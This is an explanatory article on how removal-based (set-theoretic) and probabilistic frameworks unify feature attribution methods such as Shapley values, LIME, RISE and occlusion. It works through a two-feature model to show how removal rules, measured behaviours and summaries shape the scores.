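# Set-theoretic and probabilistic unifications of feature attribution methods, and how they differ in scope

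## What is feature attribution, and what do "set-theoretic" and "probabilistic" mean here?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular input by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to that output. For example, a bank that uses a model to rate loan applications might want to know how much an applicant's income affected the rating, compared with a record of missed payments. For an image, each pixel gets a score, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the image.

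Here, a model is any function f that takes in a list of numbers and returns one number, whether it is a one-line formula or a large neural network. If the model chooses among many classes, researchers pick one class and explain only its score. The input is one particular list of numbers, and each entry is a feature, such as a pixel's brightness, a patient's age, or a 1 or 0 for whether a word occurs in a text. Attribution scores describe the model, not the world. A model may use postcode to predict illness even though postcode doesn't make anyone ill. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count confusing the model with the world as a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

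Saying that a feature "contributed" to a model's output means comparing that output with what it would have been without the feature. Many methods therefore need a baseline, a reference input whose values replace those of the missing features. For photographs, a black image is a common baseline, but the dataset average or a blurred copy of the input can also be used. The choice can change the attributions considerably.

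### A model with two features

As an example, we can explain the output of the model f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x1x2 at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The model outputs 5 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The term 2x1 depends only on the first feature, while 3x1x2 is an interaction because it adds nothing unless both features are present.

One simple way to explain the 5 is to remove each feature in turn and see how much the output falls. Setting only x1 to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 0, so x1 scores 5. Setting only x2 to 0 lowers it from 5 to 2, so x2 scores 3. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied much the same method, usually called occlusion, to photographs in 2014. They moved a grey patch across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position.

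The other simple method is to take the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. At the input (1, 1), the rate is 2 + 3x2 = 5 for x1 and 3x1 = 3 for x2. The gradient is therefore (5, 3), the same scores that removal gave.

Removal and the gradient match only because of this particular model and input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed that removing one feature at a time, with zero as the baseline, always gives the feature's value multiplied by the output's average rate of change as the feature goes from zero to that value. Here the rate for x1 does not depend on x1, so the average rate equals the rate at the input, and multiplying by a feature value of 1 changes nothing. At the input (2, 1), removal gives (10, 6) and the gradient gives (5, 6),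 so the two methods disagree on which feature matters more.

Neither has made a mistake. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05x1 + 10x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), and someone deciding where to put the next dollar should plainly choose the second investment. But suppose the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Then the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the dollar contributions a global one. (The words are a little unlucky, because most of the literature uses "local" for any explanation of a single prediction and "global" for an account of the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.)

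The scores (5, 3) add up to 8, although the output rose by only 5 between the baseline and the input. The surplus of 3 is the interaction term, which both scores include because removing either feature destroys it. Many methods require completeness, meaning that the scores must sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Here, completeness conflicts with scoring each feature by the effect of removing it. Removing x1 lowers the output by 5, removing x2 lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 5, so no pair of scores can match all three effects. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for the five methods they compared, including occlusion, the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of features only when the model behaves linearly. One number per feature is not enough to capture interactions as well, and methods differ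 partly in which of these requirements they drop.

The baseline matters just as much. If it is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), x1 is already at its baseline value, so removing it changes nothing and the removal scores become (0, 3). Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the model x1x2 at (1, 1) and Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by each feature's change along that line. It splits the credit evenly, (1/2, 1/2), when the baseline is (0, 0), but assigns all of it to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0).

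### Why researchers wanted a common description

Even in a very simple model, two methods and two baselines are enough to produce conflicting attributions. In practice there are dozens of methods, and Sarpong and Commey's survey draws on 56 papers that each introduce one. The justifications for these methods use different kinds of mathematics: fair division among the players of a game, integrals along a path, averages over random noise, and rules for passing credit backward through a network. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) says that the methods often rest on different heuristics, with no shared theory of why they work.

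*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this matters to people who use the methods. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Twenty-four thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

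Krishna and colleagues then ran six popular methods on tabular, text and image data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Another of the methods, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. On photographs, its rank correlation with Integrated Gradients was 0.001, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

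Some methods do agree closely. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work by removing whole regions, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP does the same, with weights chosen so that the result is the Shapley value, a fair-division rule from game theory. A ranking of a few regions is easier to agree on than a ranking of every pixel, so the two photograph figures are not directly comparable.

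On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but every pairing across these two groups disagreed strongly. The two groups match Ancona and colleagues' distinction between the rate of change at the input and the contribution relative to a baseline. At least some of the disagreement therefore comes from methods measuring different things.

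Users had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners such explanations and asked which they would trust, in 86% of responses the practitioners either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

Attribution methods still disagree. A study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), compared LIME with SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP. The two shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top-ranked feature, whether the borrower owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements to differences in how methods handle interactions between features and correlations among them. In the running model, for example, the interaction term 3x1x2 is the reason removal did not satisfy completeness from the start.

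When two heatmaps conflict, a reader can't tell from the conflict alone whether one method is faulty or the two are measuring different things. If both methods are cases of a single formula with different settings, the reader can compare the settings to see how the methods differ.

### Two early unifications

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing methods all summarise the model by a sum:

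g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + … + φMzM

Each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, each φ is that feature's score, and φ0 is the output with no features present. LIME has this form. So do DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass credit backward through a network, and three older methods built on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for any fixed definition of "absent", only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The sum must equal the model's output when every feature is present. Absent features must score zero. A feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The proof leaves the definition of "absent" open, and much of the later debate has been about how to choose one.

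Ancona and colleagues used gradients to unify several attribution methods. A network's gradient is a sum over all routes from input to output, where each route contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. They proved that LRP, in its most common form, is equivalent to replacing each slope with the ratio of the function's output to its input, then multiplying the result by the input feature. DeepLIFT replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the baseline, and multiplies by the feature's distance from its baseline value. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input fit the same scheme with ordinary slopes. The scheme does not extend to networks that multiply features together, as in the term 3x1x2, and on such products DeepLIFT can lose completeness, which it was designed to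 satisfy.

### Where the two labels come from

Lundberg and Lee complained that nobody could say how the methods related or when to prefer one. Three years later, they and Covert repeated the complaint in almost the same words and answered it in *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). Their much wider framework covers 26 methods and defines each by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to record, and how to summarise the effects. They call these methods "removal-based explanations" and do not present the framework as set theory.

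The labels "set-theoretic" and "probabilistic" come from *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), a computer-vision paper by Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues about why gradient heatmaps look grainy. In a passing sentence, they sort earlier unifying definitions into set-theoretic ones, citing Covert and colleagues, and probabilistic ones, citing a framework that two of them helped to write. They adopt the probabilistic view because they need to break the model's behaviour into frequencies, meaning how quickly the output oscillates as a feature's value changes, and an average over random perturbations suits that analysis better. They do not argue that the set-theoretic view is wrong or less general.

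"Set-theoretic" here describes functions whose argument is a set of features, and is unrelated to axiomatic set theory. The running model has four such sets: neither feature, x1 alone, x2 alone, and both. The function assigns them the outputs worked out above, which are 0, 2, 0 and 5 respectively. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter version of the removal framework, states that every removal-based explanation rests on such a function. The label therefore fits well enough, though it did not originate with the framework.

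The probabilistic framework comes from Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, which first appeared in 2024. It describes a method by a distribution of perturbed inputs, a quantity to compute on each of them, usually a gradient, and a way of averaging the results. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the earlier framework of Covert and colleagues "information theoretic". That name also has some basis, because Covert and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every removal-based explanation measures the information a feature carries. But it reflects this one result more than how the framework is built. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) stay closer to the original name in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they use "removal-based" as another term for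 methods that perturb the input.

So one framework has gone by three names in a few years, and "set-theoretic" and "probabilistic" are convenient labels without settled definitions. The approaches they describe overlap. The 2024 work describes its framework as inheriting from that of Covert and colleagues, and as close to theirs if theirs is read in probabilistic terms. Many removal methods withhold a feature by averaging over random replacement values, which is a probabilistic operation. The probabilistic framework also allows a finite difference (the change in output divided by the change in the feature) in place of a gradient. Moving x1 from 1 to 0 in the running model gives a finite difference of (0 − 5)/(0 − 1) = 5, the same score that removal gave.

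## How does the set-theoretic view describe an explanation method?

Covert and colleagues define a method by three choices, and any option for one can be combined with any option for the others. The first two, the removal rule and the behaviour to record, together produce a number for every subset of features. The third, the summary, condenses these numbers because there are too many for a person to read.

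### Removing features

Most models can't run with part of the input missing. The running model, f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x1x2, has no output for "x1 is 1 and x2 is unknown" until someone decides what to put in place of x2. Covert and colleagues express that decision as a subset function F(x, S), where x is the input and S is the set of features to keep. It must satisfy an invariance condition:

F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever x and x′ agree on every feature in S

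In other words, the values of the removed features must not affect F's output. If S contains only x1, F must return the same number for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 7). If F also returns f(x) when every feature is kept, Covert and colleagues call it a subset extension of f.

The simplest removal rule puts a fixed value in place of each removed feature:

F(x, S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

Here x_S stands for the kept values and r_rest for the fixed values of the other features. Occlusion and RISE, a method for images, use zeros. Fixing the values takes little compute, because each subset needs only one run of the model. But someone has to choose the values, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the criteria for choosing them can be unclear. One of its examples is a linear model of height, weight and gender. If the data code women as 1 and men as 0, a baseline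 of zero gives gender no credit in any man's prediction, and reversing the code gives it no credit in any woman's. With the dataset mean as the baseline, gender's credit no longer depends on the coding.

The other common rules average the model's output over many replacement values. Marginal averaging draws the removed features from the dataset without regard to the kept ones:

F(x, S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

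Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that match the kept features:

F(x, S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

*InstaSHAP* (2025) names fixed values, marginal averaging and conditional averaging as the three most popular rules. To see how far apart they can be, suppose that half the rows in a dataset are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1). For the running model at the input (1, 1), the subset function takes these values:

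| Features kept | Zeros | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x1 only | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| x2 only | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Scoring each feature by the effect of removing it gives (5, 3) when removed features are set to zero, (2.5, 1.5) with marginal averaging and (0, 0) with conditional averaging. Conditional averaging gives zero scores because each feature determines the other. If x1 is 1, x2 must also be 1, so removing x2 has no effect.

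Marginal averaging has a different drawback, which is that removing x2 means running the model on (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) similarly observes that marginal replacement can force a model to extrapolate to unrealistic inputs, whereas conditional replacement respects the data but changes the question. Lundberg and Lee originally proposed conditional averaging for SHAP, but the SHAP software uses marginal averaging by default. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional rule because, they argue, it alone fits both the laws of probability and the real data.

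Conditional averages are hard to estimate because even a large dataset has few rows that exactly match a given set of kept values. A surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce f's outputs while random subsets of the input are hidden, can estimate them instead. If training minimises squared error, the best possible surrogate returns the conditional average. The explanation then depends on how closely the trained surrogate approximates that average.

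A more drastic option is to train a separate model for every subset of features, as the original version of IME did in 2009. This requires no replacement values, and if each model is the best possible for its features, the results again equal the conditional averages. But the predictions for smaller subsets no longer come from f. If f learned a quirk in training, a model trained without x2 may not have it, so the comparison partly measures the difference between two training runs.

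### Rules that leave something behind

Covert and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions to the invariance condition. The first is blurring, which the image methods Meaningful Perturbations and Extremal Perturbations use to remove regions. A blurred pixel is an average of the pixels around it, including removed ones, so changing the removed region changes the blurred picture. Large, smooth objects, such as the mountain in Covert and colleagues' example, remain visible after blurring.

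The second exception is LIME for tabular data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) goes through the default code step by step. LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make an altered copy of the input, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It marks the feature as present if that bin also contains the original input's value, and absent otherwise.

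LIME therefore always replaces an absent feature's value with one from the other three bins, and which three depends on the value it is supposed to remove. Suppose the bins for age divide at 30, 45 and 60. LIME then replaces the age of a 25-year-old with one above 30, and the age of a 70-year-old with one below 60. The two people can get different values of F even if all their kept features are the same.

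Present features don't keep their exact values either, since an age of 25 can turn into any age in the lowest bin. Even when LIME marks every feature as present, the model usually runs on a neighbour of the input rather than the input itself. As a result, two people who fall in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different predictions. Covert and colleagues' formula for tabular LIME is therefore inexact, because it holds the kept features at their exact values.

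LIME for images is arguably a third exception. It divides the picture into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour, and removes some of them. The original paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), greyed them out, so Covert and colleagues list image LIME under fixed values. But according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the software by default fills each removed superpixel with its own mean colour. That colour comes from the removed pixels, so this rule fails the condition too.

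The failure matters in practice because filling a nearly uniform patch with its own mean colour barely changes the picture. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a patch can score close to zero even when the model relies on it. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a similar case, in which default LIME failed to identify the band-aid in a photograph as the most important superpixel. None of the eight replacement colours tested, including black and the mean colour of the neighbouring patches, fixed the problem. The paper notes that a superpixel's shape can also reveal its contents. A black patch in the outline of a band-aid satisfies the invariance condition if the patches are fixed in advance, but LIME derives them from the image it is explaining.

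### Choosing what to measure

The second choice turns F into a set function u(S), which gives one number for each subset of features. To explain a single prediction, u is usually the output itself, u(S) = F(x, S). When removed features are set to zero, the running model at (1, 1) has the four values in the table: u(∅) = 0, u({1}) = 2, u({2}) = 0 and u({1, 2}) = 5.

Other methods measure how wrong the model is. If y is the correct answer for this input and ℓ is a loss function, which measures the size of the error, then:

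u(S) = −ℓ(F(x, S), y)

The minus sign gives more accurate predictions a higher value. Suppose the correct answer for (1, 1) is 3 and the loss is the squared error. The four values become −9, −1, −9 and −4. Removing x1 now lowers u by 5 and removing x2 raises it by 3, so the scores are (5, −3) instead of the (5, 3) obtained from the prediction. The second score is negative because x2 raises the output past the correct answer and increases the error.

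Averaging the loss over a whole dataset gives an explanation of the model's general performance:

u(S) = −E[ℓ(F(X, S), Y)]

The best-known method of this kind is the permutation test, which Leo Breiman introduced with random forests in 2001. It shuffles one column of the data and records how much accuracy the model loses. Since the dataset loss is an average of losses on single examples, some methods that explain the dataset loss are directly related to methods that explain the loss on one example. For example, SAGE computes Shapley values of the dataset loss, and its scores are the average of the scores LossSHAP gives for individual examples. This average can hide the fact that a feature helps on some examples and hurts on others.

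A few methods replace the correct answer y with the model's own output on the full input. The loss then measures how well a subset of features reproduces that output, whether or not it is correct.

The same procedure would work for a single unit inside a neural network, or for anything else that can run with inputs missing. But a set function only records how the output changes as features are added or removed, which doesn't capture every behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No patch of the picture is responsible for the label, so the presence or absence of patches can't explain it.

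### From the set function to an explanation

The third choice is a rule that takes the whole set function and returns either one score per feature or a subset of features. Covert and colleagues call this rule an explanation mapping. I write D for the set of all features.

 

The simplest mappings look at one change per feature. Occlusion and the permutation test remove each feature from the full set:

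a_i = u(D) − u(D∖{i})

For the running model this gives (5, 3), as before. The opposite approach adds each feature to the empty set:

a_i = u({i}) − u(∅)

This gives 2 − 0 = 2 and 0 − 0 = 0. The scores (5, 3) and (2, 0) differ by 3 for each feature, which is the value of the interaction term 3x1x2.

The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Adding x1 first contributes 2 and adding it second contributes 5, so its score is 3.5. For x2, the contributions are 0 and 3, so its score is 1.5. The scores add up to 5 because each feature gets half of the interaction.

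RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, designed for image classifiers, hides random parts of the picture many times. The score of a pixel is the model's average output over the occasions when that pixel was visible:

a_i = E[u(S) | i ∈ S]

If each feature stays in with probability 1/2, x1 scores (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and x2 scores (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. These scores average outputs rather than differences between outputs, so a feature the model ignores need not score zero. Here, a third feature that the model ignored would score 1.75, the average of all four values of u. This matters little on a heatmap, where viewers compare pixels with each other, but a RISE score on its own does not show whether the model uses the feature.

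LIME fits an additive model to the set function. In Covert and colleagues' notation, it chooses the numbers b0, b1, …, bd that minimise:

Σ_S π(S) · (b0 + Σ_{i∈S} b_i − u(S))² + Ω(b1, …, bd)

The coefficients b1 to bd are the feature scores. The weight π(S) is normally larger for subsets that keep more of the input. The penalty Ω favours simple explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of features with non-zero scores.

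The scores depend heavily on the weights. With no penalty and equal weights on all four subsets, the best fit to the running model has b0 = −0.75 and scores (3.5, 1.5), and it misses every value of u by 0.75. If only the full set and the sets with one feature missing have any weight, the scores become (5, 3), the same as removing one feature at a time. If only the empty set and the single-feature sets have any weight, the scores become (2, 0), the same as adding one feature at a time to the empty set. Covert and colleagues prove that these last two matches hold for any set function, so both of the simplest mappings are special cases of LIME.

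RISE turns out to be close to LIME as well. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, as the weights become equal, LIME's score for a superpixel approaches:

2 · (E[u(S) | i ∈ S] − E[u(S)])

The first term in the brackets is the RISE score. For the running model, subtracting the average of 1.75 from (3.5, 2.5) and doubling gives (3.5, 1.5), as before. Equal-weight LIME and RISE therefore rank the features identically when they use the same features, the same removal rule and an inclusion probability of 1/2. In practice their heatmaps differ, partly because LIME's default weights are far from equal and partly because RISE doesn't use superpixels.

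Garreau and Mardaoui also tried LIME on a model simple enough to check by hand, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape was spread over p superpixels, each scored about 1/2^(p−1). If the shape covers four superpixels, each gets about 1/8, for a total of about 1/2, even though blacking out any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. Dividing the same picture into smaller superpixels would lower the scores further.

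Some mappings return a subset instead of scores. Extremal Perturbations selects the subset of a given size with the highest value, which for one feature in the running model is {1}. Other methods let the size vary and subtract a penalty λ for each feature, maximising u(S) − λ|S|. In the running model, this selects both features if λ is below 2.5 and neither if it is above, but never x1 alone. Meaningful Perturbations minimises u(D∖S) + λ|S| to find a small set whose removal leaves a low value. For any λ between 0 and 5, it selects x1 alone. "The most important features" can therefore mean different sets even with the same u, because keeping the output high requires both features, but removing x1 is enough to reduce it to zero.

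### The catalogue of methods

Five of the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues sort in this way show the range:

| Method | Removal rule | Behaviour | Summary technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Remove one feature |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Mean when included |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal averaging | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Marginal averaging | Loss over the dataset | Remove one feature |
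| L2X | Surrogate model | Loss relative to the full output | High-value subset |

The full table has 29 entries because some methods appear in more than one version. Of these, 16 explain the prediction itself and 11 use the Shapley value. Eight return a subset of features, so they are not feature attribution methods in the strict sense.

Many methods differ from each other in only one choice. Occlusion and RISE differ only in how they summarise, and SHAP with conditional averaging differs from SAGE only in the behaviour it explains. Most combinations in the table had no existing method, and Covert and colleagues filled some of these gaps with more than 60 new methods for their experiments.

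However, the three choices don't always determine the explanation. L2X has the same entry in all three columns as a later method, REAL-X, yet the two give different explanations. L2X trains its surrogate together with the model that selects the features, so the selection can pass information about the answer to the surrogate. REAL-X trains the surrogate separately to prevent this, a difference that the three choices don't capture.

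Later researchers have adjusted the scheme. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reduces it to two main choices, removal and summary. *GRANITE* has three operations, masking, behaviour and interaction. The interaction operation specifies how much of a feature's joint effects with other features counts towards its influence.

### Why exact scores can require every subset

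A model with d features has 2^d feature subsets, because each feature is either in or out, so 20 features give 1,048,576 subsets. The Shapley value, RISE and LIME with weight on every subset all use the whole set function. For example, if u({2}) were 1 instead of 0, the Shapley values of the running model would change from (3.5, 1.5) to (3, 2). An exact calculation needs u({2}) because we can't infer it from the other three values without some knowledge of how the model works.

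Removing one feature at a time takes far fewer runs, one per feature plus one for the full input. Finding the best subset of a fixed size k means checking every subset of that size, which is also infeasible for large inputs unless k is very small.

In practice, methods sample subsets of the features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so for RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues drew random masks on a 7 by 7 grid and enlarged them. That grid still allows 2^49 masks, or about 563 trillion, of which they used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another. Enlarging the masks smooths their edges, so some pixels are dimmed rather than removed. Covert and colleagues have to ignore this step to write RISE as a function of subsets.

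Image LIME uses 1,000 altered copies of the image by default. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that its scores converge as the number of copies grows, but the number that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to d^7 · e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν controls how quickly the weights fall off. At the default ν of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10^27. This is an upper bound, so far fewer copies may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 1,000 are.

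Knowing the structure of the model can remove the problem. If the features don't interact, each one adds the same amount to every subset, and d + 1 runs are enough. For decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time, using its own removal rule. When it reaches a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how much of the data went each way.

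## What can be proved about a method once it is written as a set function?

Mathematicians and economists studied set functions long before anyone used them to explain a model. In game theory, a cooperative game is a rule that assigns a number u(S) to each subset S of players, such as the profit a group of employees would make by working together. In an explanation, the players are features. Covert and colleagues show that every summary technique in their framework matches a concept from game theory, although few of the methods' inventors drew on it. Existing theorems therefore apply to these methods.

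### Dividing the output among the features

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members:

φ_i(u) = (1/d) · Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

Here d is the number of features, the sum covers every subset S that lacks feature i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of those subsets that have the same size as S. The formula averages the feature's marginal contributions over the subsets of each size, then averages over the sizes. ("Marginal" here refers to the effect of adding the feature and is unrelated to marginal averaging.) In the running model, with removed features set to zero, each feature can join one subset of size 0 and one of size 1, so the formula gives (3.5, 1.5), the same result as averaging over orders.

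The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies certain conditions, or axioms. Lundberg and Lee's three conditions are one such set, and game theorists more often use these four:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to u(D) − u(∅). This is completeness, applied to u.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature whose marginal contributions are all zero scores zero.
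- Additivity: if u is the sum of two set functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give a short proof that the dummy, symmetry, efficiency and additivity axioms determine every feature's score. The proof starts with a simple game whose value is a fixed amount if every feature in some group R is present and zero otherwise. Features outside R are dummies, so they score zero. Features inside R are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they share the amount equally. Every cooperative game is a sum of such simple games, so additivity gives the scores for any game. The running model is the sum of a game whose value is 2 when x1 is present and a game whose value is 3 when both features are present, so x1 scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and x2 scores 1.5.

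Other summaries weight the marginal contributions differently. The Banzhaf value, which grew out of John Banzhaf's work on voting power in the 1960s, gives the same weight to every subset instead of every subset size:

ψ_i(u) = (1/2^(d−1)) · Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)]

The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas coincide for two features but can differ for three. Take the model x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), again with zeros for removed features, so that u is 1 for the full set and 0 for every other subset. Adding a feature changes u only when the other two are already present, which is one of the four possible subsets of those two. The Banzhaf value is therefore 1/4 for each feature, while the Shapley value is 1/3. The Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 rather than 1, so they violate efficiency.

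LIME with equal weights and no penalty computes the Banzhaf value. Game theorists published the underlying result in 1992. It explains why scores in Garreau and Mardaoui's test of LIME on images shrink as a shape covers more superpixels. Detecting a shape spread over p superpixels is an all-or-nothing game in which every superpixel must be present, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(p−1).

In return, the Banzhaf value has a property that the Shapley value lacks. If two features merge into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. In the three-feature example, x1 and x2 have Banzhaf values of 1/4 each, and the merged feature has a value of 1/2. The pair's combined Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The property could matter to someone who groups pixels into superpixels, but it covers only the merged pair. The Banzhaf value of x3 still rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

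The table compares five summaries. It includes another axiom from Covert and colleagues' list, marginalism, which requires the scores to depend only on the marginal contributions.

| Summary technique | Marginal contributions it uses | Axioms it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | All, with equal weight for each subset size | None |
| Banzhaf value | All, with equal weight for each subset | Efficiency |
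| Remove one feature | Only the contribution to all the other features | Efficiency |
| Add one feature | Only the contribution to the empty set | Efficiency |
| Mean when included (RISE) | None, since it averages u(S) itself | Efficiency, dummy, marginalism |

Which axioms LIME satisfies depends on its settings. It satisfies additivity if there is no penalty, and symmetry if the weights depend only on subset size and the penalty treats all features alike. It satisfies efficiency only if the empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to fit those two values exactly. KernelSHAP uses such weights. For the running model, they force b0 = 0 and b1 + b2 = 5. Under these constraints, the best fit to the remaining values, u({1}) = 2 and u({2}) = 0, is (3.5, 1.5), which are the Shapley values. Software can therefore estimate Shapley values by regression on a sample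 of subsets.

Methods that return a subset of features also have a counterpart in game theory, the excess of a group, which is the group's value minus its members' total payoff. Maximising u(S) − λ|S| finds the group with the largest excess when each player's payoff is λ. These methods satisfy analogues of symmetry, dummy and marginalism, but Covert and colleagues found no set of axioms that singles out one of them.

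Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, but they accept that the choice between efficiency and the Banzhaf value's merging property may depend on the use. They also cite a user study in which people understood SHAP's charts less well than simpler explanations. The axioms' guarantees are limited because they concern u and not the model. For example, in the model x1 + x2 at (1, 1), the two features play identical roles and have equal values, but with a baseline of (0, 0.5) their Shapley values are 1 and 0.5. This is consistent with the symmetry axiom because the baseline makes the two features' contributions to u unequal.

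### Main effects and interactions

To see how much of a score comes from the summary and how much from the removal rule, it helps to split u into parts, one for each subset:

m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · u(T)

Mathematicians call m the Möbius transform of u, and game theorists call m(S) a Harsanyi dividend. It is the part of u(S) that no smaller group within S accounts for, and adding up the parts for S and all its subsets gives back u(S). (Fourier analysis of set functions splits u in a different way.) For the running model with zeros:

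m({1}) = 2 − 0 = 2

m({2}) = 0 − 0 = 0

m({1, 2}) = 5 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 3

The values 2 and 0 are the main effects of the two features, and 3 is their interaction. They match the model's terms, 2x1 and 3x1x2, because setting a feature to zero deletes every term that contains it.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to order the summaries by how much of the interactions they include. Adding one feature to the empty set gives its "pure" effect, which is the main effect alone. The Shapley value gives a "partial" effect, which also includes 1/t of each interaction among t features that the feature takes part in. Removing one feature from the full set gives the "full" effect, which includes all of those interactions. For the running model, the pure, partial and full effects are (2, 0), (3.5,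 1.5) and (5, 3). The Banzhaf value also gives a partial effect, but each feature's share is 1/2^(t−1), so interactions among many features contribute almost nothing to it.

If a feature's pure and full effects differ, it must take part in an interaction, and checking this takes only four values of u. Fumagalli and colleagues tried this on a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, using the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive. The pairwise scores showed that the change came from its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". A single list of scores would have shown "but" as either positive or negative, depending on which effect it reported.

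### Separating the removal rule from the summary

The numbers m(S) describe one prediction. Statisticians have long split whole functions in the same way, with a technique called functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance). It writes a function as a constant, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ_i f_i(x_i) + Σ_{i<j} f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

To find the term for a group S, one removes all the other features and subtracts the terms for the smaller groups within S, so the term depends on how features are removed. Fumagalli and colleagues define three versions, which use a fixed baseline, marginal averaging and conditional averaging. They prove that, when u is the model's prediction at x, each m(S) equals the corresponding term of the decomposition at x. The summary only determines how to share out these terms.

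The earlier dataset, in which half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), shows the two choices at work. The table gives the interaction and three pairs of scores for the running model at (1, 1):

| | Zeros | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction m({1, 2}) | 3 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Add one feature | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Shapley value | (3.5, 1.5) | (1.75, 0.75) | (1.25, 1.25) |
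| Remove one feature | (5, 3) | (2.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |

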